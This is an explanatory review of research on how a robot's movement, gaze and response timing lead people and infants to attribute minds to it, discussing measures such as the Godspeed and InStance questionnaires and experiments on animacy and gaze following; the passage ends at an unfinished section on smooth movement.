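# How Movement, Gaze and Timing Lead People to Attribute Minds to Robots

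## What it means to attribute a mind to a robot, and how it is measured

Mind attribution means treating or describing something as having mental states, such as aims, attention or feelings, whether or not it has them. People do this constantly with one another and often with animals, and research in psychology and robotics shows that they do it with robots too. A robot's build and face affect these attributions, as do how it moves, where it turns its eyes and how soon it responds when someone speaks to it. Measuring how people respond to a robot cannot show whether it has a mind.

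On 5 November 2025, the Chinese carmaker XPeng presented a humanoid robot, IRON, at its headquarters in Guangzhou. IRON walked down the stage with the poise of a model, and many people online insisted that it was a woman in disguise, as City News Service reported in *Too Human to Be a Robot*. The next morning, XPeng's chief executive, He Xiaopeng, released a video of the robot's inner workings. At another live event that evening, the company switched IRON on and cut open the covering of its leg, which Gordon (2025), in *China's robots—from 'factory brains' to vacuums that can pick up your socks*, describes as an attempt to dispel the rumours. XPeng plans to try IRON as a sales assistant in its stores in early 2027, according to Xinhua's *Xpeng's humanoid robot IRON takes the stage* (2026).

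The episode is only an anecdote, and a slightly odd one, because the doubters did not attribute a mind to a robot. They took the walk as evidence that they were watching a human. IRON also had a human outline and a soft covering, so no one can tell how much the walk alone influenced them. But their reaction does show that "it seems human", when said of a robot, may express at least four different judgements.

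### Alive, purposeful, feeling, deserving of care

A robot's animacy is its appearance of being alive. People attribute agency to it when it seems able to perceive, pursue goals and choose actions. They attribute experience, in this field's technical sense, when it seems able to feel, for example, pain, fear or pleasure. Moral concern is a further step, and means giving weight to what happens to something for its own sake.

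People can make any of these judgements without making the next. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) describes a survey in which one character was a man in a persistent vegetative state, who breathed and slept but did not appear to make purposeful movements. He was plainly alive, yet respondents saw little agency in him, according to the Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007). People can also attribute agency without experience. In *Feeling robots and human zombies* (Gray and Wegner, 2012), some participants read a description of a supercomputer that could plan ahead, control itself and act independently. On scales from 1 to 5, they rated it an average of 3.97 for agency and 1.03 for experience. The description largely determined the agency rating, but it did not rule out feeling, and hardly anyone attributed any to the computer.

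People can also attribute feelings to a machine without believing that it deserves care. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults and asked them to suppose that some AI systems had subjective experience. Both groups were divided on whether people should protect such systems' welfare for the systems' own sake.

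People do not make these judgements in a fixed order. Respondents to the 2007 survey judged a five-month-old baby to be high in experience but low in agency. One judgement can also affect another. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 2,702 people that varied whether a written description presented an AI as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Reading that the AI was sentient also made people think it more autonomous, while reading that it was autonomous had a smaller effect on how sentient they thought it was.

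Sentience here means the actual capacity for feelings that are good or bad for the one who has them. This is stricter than its meaning in everyday talk about machines and close to the definition that Dreksler and colleagues use. When psychologists measure experience, they measure how much of it observers attribute to the robot, so a robot could score high on experience without being sentient.

### The intentional stance

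Much of the research on robots takes its central idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three strategies for predicting what something will do. Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) explain them in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* The physical stance relies on the laws of physics, as when a chemist predicts how molecules will behave. The design stance relies on what something was built to do, as when a driver presses the brake pedal and expects the car to slow down, without needing to know about the atoms in the brakes. The intentional stance explains and predicts behaviour by beliefs and desires instead of by mechanism.

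In Dennett's procedure, the observer first decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, then works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and then which desires. The observer predicts that it will act on those beliefs to satisfy those desires. For example, someone who has never seen a robot vacuum cleaner's software can correctly predict that it will head for the hall by assuming that it "wants" to recharge and "thinks" the dock is there.

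People can take the intentional stance toward a vacuum cleaner even if it doesn't want anything. The stance is useful when it predicts behavior well, and people drop it when another works better. Marchesi and colleagues give the example of a smartphone owner who hears a beep and takes the design stance, thinking that a message has arrived. When the voice assistant gives a wrong answer, the same owner may switch to the intentional stance and ask the phone why it is so stupid.

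The stance is also narrower than anthropomorphism, which covers any human trait that people project onto things, including faces in clouds. The stance mainly concerns beliefs, desires and intentions, so it is much closer to agency than to experience. For example, a person can play a whole game against a chess program by asking what it is trying to do, without ever supposing that it minds losing.

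### Two dimensions of perceived mind

Gray and colleagues derived the distinction between agency and experience from a large online survey, which collected 2,399 completed questionnaires from 2,040 people. Respondents compared thirteen characters: seven living human forms, ranging from a seven-week-old fetus to the respondent, and a frog, a family dog, a wild chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and a robot. Each questionnaire covered one mental capacity, such as feeling pain or making plans, or one personal judgement, such as which character the respondent liked more. Respondents rated all 78 possible pairs on a five-point scale. For example, they judged whether a five-year-old girl was more capable of feeling pain than a chimpanzee, less capable, or equally capable.

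The researchers then averaged the ratings for each character on each of the 18 capacities and looked at which capacities rose and fell together. Two factors accounted for nearly all the variation. One, experience, included eleven capacities: hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. The other, agency, included seven: self-control, morality, memory, recognising emotions, planning, communication and thought. Characters rated higher in agency tended to be seen as more deserving of punishment, and people tended to be more reluctant to harm characters rated higher in experience.

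Experience and agency are less distinct than later summaries suggest. Experience accounted for 88 per cent of the variance and agency for 8, so a single scale from "no mind" to "adult human mind" would capture most of the differences among these thirteen characters. Some capacities belong almost entirely to one factor: hunger had a loading (roughly, a correlation with the factor) of 0.97 on experience and 0.15 on agency, and self-control showed the reverse pattern. But consciousness loaded 0.71 on experience and 0.69 on agency, so asking whether a robot seems "conscious" does not show which of the two the respondent has in mind.

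Later work has not always found two dimensions. *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* (Weisman, Dweck and Markman, 2017) found three, labelled body, heart and mind. In *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, a 2024 experiment, analysis of people's ratings of a robot first produced a third factor for understanding emotion and morality, and the researchers got two factors only by fixing the number in advance. Agency and experience are best treated as a useful division, and most of the evidence on robots uses it.

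The robot in the 2007 survey was Kismet, a mechanical head from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with movable eyes, lips and ears. According to the summary in *Edible agents with perceptible minds*, respondents rated it below adult humans on both agency and experience, with the wider gap on experience. *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI* describes the result as moderate agency and low experience. Respondents judged Kismet from a photograph and two sentences, without meeting it or seeing it move. According to the text, Kismet "perceives" social signals and delivers "his own signals back" through gaze direction, facial expression, posture and babble. That wording already suggests a mind and may have raised the agency score. The survey therefore gives a baseline for how people judge a sociable robot from a description, but it did not test how seeing the eyes move would change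 that judgment.

### Asking people

Explicit measures record what people say about a robot's mind. The most common is probably the Godspeed questionnaire, which has five scales for anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence and perceived safety. Each item is a pair of opposite adjectives, such as dead–alive for animacy or unpleasant–pleasant for likeability, rated from 1 to 5. The eye-tracking study *In natural interaction with embodied robots, we prefer it when they follow our gaze* used two of the scales, with five items each, so a robot could score between 5 and 25 on each scale.

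Godspeed is quick and lets researchers compare robots, but it is a poor measure of whether people attribute minds to them. Its anthropomorphism scale combines a rating from "unconscious" to "conscious" with one from "moving rigidly" to "moving elegantly". If an experimenter makes a robot's arm move more smoothly and the score goes up, participants may only have noticed the smoother movement.

Marchesi and colleagues built the InStance questionnaire to find out whether people take the intentional stance toward iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. Each of its 34 items shows three photographs of iCub doing something, with a slider between a mechanical explanation and a mental one. Live Science's *Human-like robot tricks people into thinking it has a mind* describes an item in which iCub picks a tool from a table, and the two explanations are that it "grasped the closest object" and that it "was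 fascinated by tool use". Scores range from 0 (wholly mechanical) to 100 (wholly mental).

Among 106 Italian speakers the average was 40.73, a mild preference for mechanism. The researchers found that this differed significantly from zero, but that shows little, because the slider starts at 50 and any answer not dragged all the way to zero raises the average above it. The differences between items are more informative. One sequence averaged 78.16 and another 10.07, although both showed the same robot with the same facial expression. Answers also tended to cluster towards the two ends of the scale, as though people picked a single kind of explanation for each scene.

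In *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021) shortened the test by giving the items to 353 French speakers and keeping the twelve that were most consistent with one another. These fell into two groups, scenes in which iCub interacted with a person (average score 50.78) and scenes in which it was alone (30.62). This difference only hints that context affects scores, because the first study found no such split and the sentences also differ from scene to scene. Scores on both groups correlated at about 0.4 with ratings of iCub's agency, which is some evidence that the test measures the intentional stance.

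The test has no human baseline. Marchesi and colleagues tried to create one but gave up, because an explanation such as "calibration of motors" sounds absurd when the photograph shows a person, and participants found the task very strange. We therefore don't know how far 40.73 is from the score that photographs of a person would get. Participants must also lean towards one of two ready-made sentences, though they may not have thought of either explanation themselves.

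Agency and experience scales measure the attribution of mind more directly. Gray and Wegner asked people how far they agreed that "this robot has the capacity to feel pain" or "to feel fear", and asked the same about planning actions and exercising self-control. Of the three instruments, only these scales separate feeling from doing. Their weakness is in how researchers report the results. After a twelve-second video of a robot called Kaspar, people who had seen its humanlike face rated its capacity for experience higher than people who had seen only the wiring at its back, and the difference was statistically reliable. But the averages were 1.71 and 1.30 on a scale where 1 means "not at all", so neither group thought Kaspar could feel very much.

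All such measures have difficulty with figurative language. People may say a robot "wants to get past" only because it is shorter than describing a path planner and an obstacle map. Marchesi and colleagues acknowledge that people may not attribute mental states to robots but treat them *as if* they had them. Gray and Wegner similarly distinguish calling a car "upset" from deeper judgements about what can feel. Responses on the InStance slider cannot show this difference, because a respondent who finds "was fascinated" the livelier caption will drag the cursor to the same spot as one who believes it.

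Follow-up questions can help distinguish people who believe a robot has a mental state from those who are speaking loosely, because a belief should affect their other answers. Someone who really thinks that a robot is afraid of the stairs should expect it to avoid other drops, think that reassurance might help, and perhaps feel some discomfort at pushing it towards the edge. Someone who was speaking loosely will reject these implications as soon as a researcher raises them. Few studies ask such questions. Even sincere answers can come from reflection about robots in general. *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots*, a 2019 critique of these methods, objects that surveys with written scenarios or pictures capture how people think about a behaviour, not how they react to it.

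### Timing and tracking people

Implicit measures are meant to capture people's reactions to a robot through response times, eye movements or motor behaviour, without requiring them to say anything about minds. Ghiglino (2020) argues in *The distracted robot* that research on human–robot interaction has relied too heavily on questionnaires and interviews and should borrow more of these implicit methods from cognitive neuroscience.

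In a gaze-cueing trial, a robot turns its eyes or head to the left or right, and a moment later a letter appears on one side. The participant presses a key to identify the letter. Gaze cueing is how much faster participants respond when the letter appears where the robot has just looked. A faster response shows that the robot's gaze moved their attention, but they may not have thought about what the robot sees, since an arrow on a screen can also speed people up.

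To measure motor interference, researchers ask a participant to swing an arm up and down while a robot opposite swings its arm from side to side, and sensors record how far the participant's hand strays from the vertical. If the hand is less steady than when the robot makes a matching movement, this suggests that the brain processes the robot's movement in some of the same ways as the participant's own. This overlap may help people understand actions, or it may be a by-product of seeing a certain pattern of speed. Either way, the interference is evidence about how people process movement, and it takes a further argument to connect it to attributing a mind.

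In a temporal binding task, the participant watches a robot press a button, hears a tone a fraction of a second later and estimates the time between the two. People tend to judge the interval between a deliberate action and its effect as shorter than it was, so a shortened estimate might mean that the participant treated the robot's press as intentional. But knowing that one event causes another may also shorten the estimate. A control condition in which a plainly mindless device presses the same button helps separate the two explanations.

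None of these three tasks measures experience. Following a robot's gaze, for example, is not evidence that a person thinks the robot can suffer. Pekçetin, Evsen and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Perception at Play*, tried to measure both agency and experience in a live experiment. Each of their 160 participants sat before a display that turned transparent for six seconds at a time. Behind it, either a human actor or Pepper, a humanoid robot on a wheeled base, performed one of eight short actions: waving, saluting, blowing a kiss, playing peek-a-boo, drinking, jogging, driving or shooting an arrow. The display then went opaque and the participant clicked "high" or "low" to rate agency in some blocks and experience in others. The computer recorded the choice, the time it took and the path of the mouse, since a path that bends towards the rejected answer suggests hesitation.

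Participants rated the robot, Pepper, "high" for agency about as often as the human. They rated it "high" for experience less often, which fits the 2007 survey even though these participants had a moving robot nearby. They also took longer to judge the robot on both dimensions. Participants answered "high" for experience more often when the gesture was directed at someone than when the actor did something like drinking or jogging. However, the published tests treat actor and action separately, so they do not show whether a wave raised experience ratings as much for Pepper as for the human.

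This test is only partly implicit. Participants knew that they were rating the capacity to do or to feel and had up to thirty seconds to decide, so their choice of "high" or "low" is as explicit as a questionnaire answer. The response times and mouse paths are implicit measures, but slower responses to a robot could reflect either doubt about its mind or unfamiliarity with robots. The lack of a reliable difference in agency scores also does not prove that people saw the two as equals.

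### Three families of cue, and the person behind the curtain

Three kinds of behaviour prompt these judgements. Movement covers whether a robot starts moving by itself, whether it changes course to reach something, and how its limbs speed up and slow down. Gaze includes mutual gaze, when two parties look at each other's eyes, and gaze following, when one looks where the other has turned to look. Timing covers response latency, which is the time between an event, such as the end of a question, and the start of the robot's response. It also covers contingency, which means that one party's behaviour depends on what the other has just done.

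Movement, gaze and timing are hard to separate in a working robot. When a robot turns its head after someone calls its name, the turn is a movement, it redirects the eyes, and it comes after some delay. To attribute an effect to one cue, experimenters have to hold the other two constant. Pekçetin and colleagues did not design the gestures in their test to do this, and a wave differs from a jog in its path and speed as well as in being directed at somebody.

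Many of the experiments also use a Wizard-of-Oz set-up, in which a hidden operator controls the robot while participants believe, or are left to assume, that it is acting by itself. Pekçetin and colleagues ran Pepper this way, using actions they had animated beforehand, and took participants backstage at the end. The set-up lets researchers test behaviour that no available software can produce, and keep it much the same across participants.

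How much an operator's involvement matters depends on what the operator does. Starting a prepared wave on schedule adds little. An operator who listens to the participant and chooses when to nod supplies human perception and timing, so a participant who senses a mind at work is, in a sense, correct. Such results show how people would respond to a robot with these abilities, but they do not carry over to a product whose own software must hear the question, work out that it has ended and find an answer.

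## Self-started movement, goals and responsiveness

A robot has a body and often a face, so it is hard to tell how much of an impression of agency comes from its behaviour. Psychologists have avoided this problem by showing people dots, cardboard triangles and furry lumps, and varying what they do.

Heider and Simmel made the best-known film of this kind for *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944). They placed a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc on a lit glass plate and photographed them, moving them a little between exposures. The only other figure was a rectangle with a section that opened and closed like a door. In about two and a half minutes, the two triangles knock into each other, the disc goes into the rectangle, and the large triangle goes in after it. The disc gets out, and the large triangle follows the other two shapes twice around the rectangle before those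 two leave the screen. The large triangle then strikes the rectangle's walls until they break.

Thirty-four undergraduate women watched the film and wrote down what happened in it. Only one described the shapes almost entirely in geometric terms, though she called the large triangle "he" at one point. All the others described living beings, mostly people and in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical version, two men fight over a girl, who is afraid of one of them and escapes with the other.

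Heider and Simmel told another 36 women to treat the shapes as people and then asked them questions. Thirty-five described the large triangle as aggressive, mean, domineering or something similar, and 33 said the disc went into the house out of fear or for shelter. The women's answers agreed closely, but questions such as "Why did the two triangles fight?" presuppose a fight, so the first group's free descriptions are better evidence that people see agents without prompting.

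The agreement seems to come from details of the movement. The small triangle and the disc arrive and leave together, so viewers took them for a couple or for friends. The large triangle hits more often and drives the small one backwards, so they thought it was strong. When 44 other women saw the film in reverse, all but two still described human actions, but their stories varied much more. One wrote about a man struggling with Fate, and another about a prisoner and his executioner. Viewers apparently see moving shapes as people easily, but their agreement about what the shapes want depends on the order of events.

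Viewers also wrote about fear, rage and joy, but calling a cardboard triangle "blinded by rage" may be only a figure of speech.

### A single dot

The film has too much plot to show which features of movement matter. Patrice Tremoulet and Jacob Feldman used a single dot in *Perception of animacy from the motion of a single object* (2000). The dot changed its speed or direction once as it moved. Participants imagined that it was a particle under a microscope and rated how alive it looked on a scale from 1 to 7. Their ratings were higher the more the dot accelerated and the more sharply it turned. A likely reason is that nothing visible had pushed it, so the change seemed to come from inside the dot.

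A later experiment, *Motion context and animacy*, replicated this effect and then added a stationary rectangle to the dark screen. When the dot changed velocity just as it reached the rectangle, observers tended not to see the change as intentional, whether or not the dot left along the path that physics predicts for a bounce. The rectangle gave observers an outside cause for the change, which weakened the impression that the dot was alive.

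Tremoulet and Feldman (2006), in *The influence of spatial context and the role of intentionality*, found that surroundings can also strengthen the impression that a dot is alive, and that people's judgements of whether it was alive correlated with their judgements of whether it had intentions. They concluded that seeing something as animate involves, and may even require, attributing some minimal mental capacity to it. This can hardly be true of animacy in general, as the man in a vegetative state in Gray and colleagues' survey shows. It is more plausible for moving dots, because observers have only the dot's path as evidence.

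### The shortest way to a goal

A dot that swerves for no reason may look alive, but it gives observers little idea of what it is trying to do. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), György Gergely and colleagues studied how infants recognise a goal. Csibra and Gergely describe the method in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998). Infants repeatedly watched a small circle approach a large circle by jumping over a rectangle between the two, until the infants lost interest. The researchers then removed the rectangle. In some test events the small circle made the same jump, and in others it went straight to the large circle.

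Infants looked longer at the jump, even though they had already seen it many times. Because infants usually look longer at what is new or unexpected, the researchers inferred that they had expected the small circle to take the shortest path now available and were surprised when it jumped over nothing. Later work found the same pattern at nine months.

Csibra and Gergely call this expectation the principle of rational action. An observer relates an action to its end state and to the physical constraints on reaching that state. The end state explains the action only if the action is the most sensible way of reaching it under those constraints. Jumping is a sensible way to reach the large circle while the rectangle is in the way, but not after the rectangle has gone.

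A delivery robot gives onlookers the same kind of evidence when it steers around a chair, then drives straight ahead once someone has moved the chair. If it still made the detour with the chair gone, it would look more like a machine replaying a route.

Infants could form this expectation without attributing a mind to anything, despite the title of the 1995 paper. Csibra and Gergely illustrate this with the joke about why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" explains the crossing by its outcome, while "It wanted to be on the other side" attributes a desire to the chicken. An infant can predict the small circle's path just from knowing where the rectangle and the large circle are. An explanation needs to include beliefs only when they differ from reality, as when someone walks around a hole that is no longer there.

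Csibra and Gergely admitted that their evidence also fits the richer view that infants attribute desires to the circle. They suggested testing children with autism, who often have difficulty with tasks about other people's beliefs. If these children still expected efficient paths, that would suggest that this expectation is separate from the ability to reason about beliefs. Nobody had run the test when they wrote.

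### Why moving by itself is not enough

Some early theories held that self-started movement is, on its own, a sign of an agent. Rapport Munro, Allritz and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees attribute agency to virtual animals, but not to self-propelled shapes*, tested this idea with six chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo. The chimpanzees used a touchscreen to steer through a virtual arena and catch a pig or a boar, which earned them fruit. In half of the trials they could not win, because a competitor stood near the prey and the prey fell over before they could reach it.

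The four competitors were two monkeys, a blue cube and a red pyramid. One monkey and one shape moved to the prey by themselves, while the other monkey and the other shape stayed still beside it. The researchers recorded whether the chimpanzee directed an emotional response at the competitor, for example by banging on its image, spitting or vocalising. Each chimpanzee completed 240 trials.

The chimpanzees responded significantly more often to the monkeys than to the shapes (p = 0.004), although they lost equally often to both. In trials where the competitor left the prey alone, they responded to the monkeys 24 times and to the shapes twice, which makes it less likely that they were just frustrated at losing. The difference between moving and stationary competitors was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

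Self-propulsion may still make a difference despite that result. The study tested only six chimpanzees, and movement had a significant effect on two of them when the researchers analysed each one separately. The monkeys also walked on their limbs while the shapes glided, so the comparison does not fully separate the effect of an animal's shape from that of its way of moving. The study provides good evidence that looking like an animal matters to chimpanzees, but weak evidence about movement.

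Rapport Munro and colleagues review human research that makes a stronger case. Children and adults treat a new object as an intentional agent when it seems to control what it does, for instance when it chooses between two targets, goes around an obstacle or exchanges signals with somebody. Random self-started movement alone is not enough. This is compatible with the single-dot findings, because a dot can look alive without seeming to perceive anything or to have a goal.

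Self-propulsion still contributes when other evidence is present. Infants treat a featureless box as an agent if they see it move towards a goal, but not if a rod runs from the box to somewhere out of view, since something else may be pushing it. They also expect an object that moves by itself to have insides if it has fur or responds to others, but they do not expect this of an object that stays still, even if it has fur or responds. The source of a movement therefore seems to matter most when the movement already looks purposeful.

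### Responding to the infant

An object that stays in one place can also seem to be an agent if it responds to what others do. In an early study, John Watson hung a mobile over the cribs of two-month-olds and made it move when they did. After a few days the infants smiled and cooed at it, while infants whose mobile moved independently of them did not.

Responsiveness alone cannot distinguish agents from objects, however, because a mirror image moves exactly as the person in front of it does and a piano sounds whenever someone presses a key. From about four months, infants prefer things that respond to them often but not every time, which is roughly how other people behave.

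Movellan and Watson (2002), in *The Development of Gaze Following as a Bayesian Systems Identification Problem*, report an experiment they ran in 1986 with a robot head, a box with patterned sides and no face. Fourteen infants, aged about ten months, spent three and a half minutes with the robot, which responded to their sounds and sudden movements with lights and sounds. Movellan watched for these behaviours himself and signalled them to the computer with a joystick. Another 14 infants were yoked controls. For each of them, the robot repeated the lights, sounds and turns from another infant's session at the same times, so it was just as active but did not respond to what the infant did.

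Infants with the responsive robot vocalised or moved suddenly about 10 times a minute, compared with about two in the control group. Some seemed to be testing the robot by making a sound, waiting for the reply, watching quietly for around ten seconds and then trying again. One laughed and "talked" so loudly that a staff member came in to check that nothing was wrong. When the robot later turned to one side, infants in the responsive group looked in that direction on 32 per cent of trials, compared with 18 per cent in the control group.

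This experiment inspired a larger one by Johnson, Slaughter and Carey (1998), in *Whose gaze will infants follow?* They tested 83 twelve-month-olds, most with a lopsided, dog-sized object covered in brown fake fur. For some infants it had eyes, a nose and ears, and for others it had no face. It either responded to the infant, beeping after the infant's sounds and flashing a light after the infant's movements, or it produced the same amount of activity at the same rate as it had for another infant, regardless of what the current infant did. Another group faced an adult stranger, who replied with winks and phrases such as "really".

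After a minute of this, the object or the stranger turned 45 degrees towards one of two unlit lamps and stayed there for about eight seconds. Each infant saw four turns. The researchers counted the infant's looks to the side that matched the turn and subtracted looks to the other side, so a score of zero meant no preference. They excluded three infants, two because the object had responded to them too much or too little for their condition and one because of an unusually high number of looks.

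| What the infant faced | Infants analysed | Mean score | Infants who looked more in the direction of the turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive person | 15 | 1.62 | 10 |
| Responsive object with a face | 13 | 1.54 | 10 |
| Responsive object without a face | 20 | 1.35 | 14 |
| Unresponsive object with a face | 13 | 1.18 | 8 |
| Unresponsive object without a face | 19 | −0.46 | 6 |

The first four means are reliably above zero, and the last is not. Either a face or responsiveness was therefore enough for infants to follow the object, and having both added little. The unresponsive, faceless object also beeped, flashed and turned by itself, which is direct evidence that self-started behaviour is not enough. Infants followed the stranger no more than they followed the responsive object with a face, though with groups of 15 and 13 only a large difference would have been detectable.

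The effect is only a tendency. Infants looked away from the object about four times per trial, often to the wrong side. Any look left or right counted, even if it missed the lamp.

The yoked controls also did not equalise what infants saw before the session, when an assistant greeted the object. The responsive object turned to her, beeped and flashed, while the unresponsive one did nothing. Infants in the responsive conditions had therefore already seen the object answer an adult and turn towards something worth looking at. This cannot explain why infants followed the unresponsive object when it had a face, but it may have raised the scores for the responsive object without a face.

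In both experiments, a hidden person responded to the infants. Deligianni and colleagues (2011) automated the exchange. Eight-month-olds watched an animated object that took turns with them, moving in response to their gaze, and they later followed its orientation. Evidently, a simple program can produce the effect if it responds to the infant's gaze.

### Watching a robot with someone else

People often first see a robot while it is interacting with somebody else. In *"Social" robots are psychological agents for infants*, Meltzoff, Brooks and colleagues (2010) studied infants in this situation. They divided 64 eighteen-month-olds into four groups of 16 and showed each infant a 50-centimetre-tall metallic humanoid for under two minutes. The robot never responded to the infant.

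In the social-interaction group, an adult played with the robot. When she asked where its tummy was, it touched its torso, and when she raised her arm, it raised its own. Later the robot moved first and she copied it. A hidden operator triggered each response, and the computer stored the sequence and replayed it exactly for two other groups. In one of these groups the adult sat still, and in the other she performed her part in reverse order, so that her actions no longer matched the robot's. In the last group she performed her part while the robot stayed still.

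The adult then left, and the robot turned its head four times towards one of two identical, silent toys. Thirteen of the 16 infants in the social-interaction group followed its gaze at least once. In the other groups, seven infants did so after seeing the robot move beside the motionless adult, nine after the mismatched exchange and three after seeing the robot ignore her.

Following once in four trials is a lenient standard, because an infant who glances around at random will often meet it. The researchers also gave each infant a score from −4 to +4, adding a point for each trial in which the infant looked first at the correct toy and subtracting one for each in which it looked first at the wrong toy. The mean score was reliably above zero only for the social interaction, at 0.56. It was 0.38 with the motionless adult, 0.06 for the mismatch and −0.31 for the motionless robot.

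The published tests compare all four groups together, so they don't establish that the social-interaction group differed reliably from each of the others. A gap of 13 to 9 between groups of 16 could easily arise by chance. The social-interaction group differed most clearly from the group whose robot ignored the adult. Meltzoff and colleagues suggest that infants in that second group may have been gathering evidence that the robot could *not* see. The results support less strongly their suggestion that imitation is an especially powerful cue, because the social-interaction group's robot also took turns and answered questions.

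### When a prompt reply is not enough

A robot can respond every time but with the wrong kind of content. In *Co-dependency of exchanged behaviors is a cue for agency attribution*, Tauzin and Gergely (2021) kept the timing of replies constant and varied their content. They showed 144 infants, 48 in each condition, animations of two drop-shaped figures that faced each other and took turns producing three sounds.

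In the identical condition, each figure repeated the other's sounds exactly, so A–B–C always led to A–B–C. In the unpredictable condition, the reply shared no sounds with the previous sequence, so A–B–C might lead to D–E–F. In the variable condition, the first sound stayed the same, the second sound changed half the time and the third always changed, so A–B–C might lead to A–B–E or A–D–E. One figure then turned towards one of two objects.

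Infants looked longer at the object the figure had turned towards than at the other object, but only in the variable condition. Tauzin and Gergely argue that in a useful exchange, each reply relates to the last message without merely repeating it. An exact repeat carries no new information, and an unrelated reply doesn't show that the other party has taken the message in.

The effect was small. In the variable condition, adjusted looking scores were 0.060 for the indicated object and −0.009 for the other. The researchers also tested only the unpredictable group anew, and took the data for the identical and variable conditions from their 2019 study. The finding is a reason to expect that a robot that echoes people, or answers promptly with something irrelevant, will seem less like an agent than its timing alone would suggest. But it does not establish exactly how predictable a robot should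 be to seem like an agent.

Beier and Carey (2013), in *Contingency Is Not Enough*, found that the behaviour of whoever the object responds to also matters. They tested 12- and 13-month-olds in groups of 25, using a furry, faceless object like the one in the 1998 experiment. This time the object responded to an experimenter instead of the infant. Its beeps and flashes were the same in every condition.

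In two experiments, infants spent more time looking in the direction the object turned after the experimenter had chatted with it and smiled at it. They also did so after he had clapped his hands at it playfully, but this result was less secure because it disappeared under two other common ways of scoring looks. When he knocked two sticks together with a neutral expression, the infants did not follow the object's turn, though it had responded just as promptly. This was true whether he watched his hands or gazed intently at the object. In both cases, the data were about five times as likely if knocking the sticks had no effect, compared with staying silent, as if it had one.

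Adults showed a similar pattern. Beier and Carey replaced the fur with a smooth green surface and asked 89 adults why the object had turned. After a conversation, 11 of 19 used psychological terms, such as wanting to talk to the lights. Six of 20 did so when the experimenter had talked to the object without getting a reply, and two of 17 did so after the stick-clapping. In another condition, the object exchanged signals with a bundle of pink foam tubes wrapped in Christmas lights, and two of 17 used psychological terms. The adults presumably all knew the object was a prop, so they may have been speaking loosely.

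Beier and Carey conclude that people watching an exchange from outside need to recognise it as social before they treat responsiveness as a sign of agency. Infants who take part themselves appear to need less evidence, since a response to a kick or a glance can be enough. It is unclear how Beier and Carey's conclusion fits with Tauzin and Gergely's animations, in which no person spoke or smiled. Perhaps a reply that reuses part of the previous message is enough to make an exchange look social, whereas beeping after a knock is not. None of these experiments tests that explanation directly.

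These conclusions rest on groups of 13 to 48 infants, and findings from small infant studies don't always replicate. A well-known 2007 experiment found that infants preferred a character who helped another up a hill to one who pushed it down. When Kelsey Lucca and colleagues repeated the experiment across dozens of laboratories for the ManyBabies project, more than 500 infants chose the helper only about half the time. This result does not refute the gaze-following studies, which tested a different claim. The effect of a responsive object has also appeared repeatedly, although Carey took part in both the 1998 study and the 2013 replications. There is much less evidence for the finer contrasts, such as the one between playful clapping and conversation.

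### Attention, reward or a mind

Even if the findings hold up, infants might follow an object's turn without attributing a mind to it. The object may simply have caught their attention, so their eyes move with it. They may also have learned that looking where others turn is often rewarding. *Infants learn to follow gaze in stages* describes a robot that learned to follow gaze through social reinforcement, which shows that a learner can acquire the behaviour without first understanding what others intend. Experimenters have also used rewards to partly train eight- and nine-month-olds to follow an adult's head turns.

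Several controls count against the simplest version of the attention account. The yoked objects were as active as the responsive ones. Johnson and colleagues used the same shape and turn in all four object conditions, and infants looked away from the object about equally often in each. Meltzoff and colleagues counted a response only if the infant looked at a toy more than a metre away for at least a third of a second, so watching the robot's head move was not enough. In Tauzin and Gergely's study, infants looked at the turning figure for a similar proportion of the time in all three conditions.

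But robots that are equally active may not be equally interesting to infants. Movellan and Watson noticed that their control infants looked bored after a few moments, while many of those with the responsive robot clearly enjoyed themselves. An excited infant may be more likely to follow anything. The bystander experiments are less open to this objection because the object did not respond to the infant. Still, a lively game may be more engaging to watch than a robot waving at someone who ignores it.

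Rewards during the experiment cannot explain most of the results either. Movellan and Watson's study is the most open to this explanation, since infants saw the robot turn towards a box that was making sounds. But when the robot turned towards the opposite box, which had not been active, infants in the responsive group still looked there more often than controls did. Meltzoff and colleagues avoided the problem by never letting the robot turn its head sideways before the test and by using toys that did nothing. Beier and Carey switched on the lamps on both sides after every turn, so infants saw lamps light up whichever way they looked.

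These controls do not rule out earlier learning at home. By their first birthday, infants have spent months with people who respond to them and often turn towards interesting things. They could learn to follow the turns of whatever responds in that way, and then do the same with a furry object or a robot. Movellan and Watson favour this kind of explanation. They propose that infants group things by how they respond, and behave towards a new member of a group in ways that have worked with the others. Johnson and colleagues accept that such an account could describe their data, but argue that attributing intentions explains why responsiveness would be a useful guide to what to follow.

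Both accounts predict that an infant will look at what a responsive robot faces, but only the second implies that the infant treats the robot as something that sees. A better test would vary whether the one who turns can see. Meltzoff and colleagues cite studies in which infants of 12 to 18 months followed a person's turn less when a blindfold, a screen or closed eyes blocked the person's view. However, Johnson and colleagues cite earlier work in which infants were more likely to follow a head turn with the eyes closed than a movement of the eyes alone. Infants could also learn from experience that the turns of people with closed eyes seldom lead to anything interesting. The dispute therefore remains open even for human gaze, and with a robot it is also unclear whether infants take its cameras for eyes.

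## Smooth and humanlike movement

Two robots can reach for the same cup along the same line in the same time, yet one can move smoothly and the other jerkily. Robot designers often prefer smooth movement because they expect it to make a robot seem more alive. Experiments testing this have had mixed results, and very few have tested whether smoothness also makes a robot seem to have a mind.

### What makes a reach smooth

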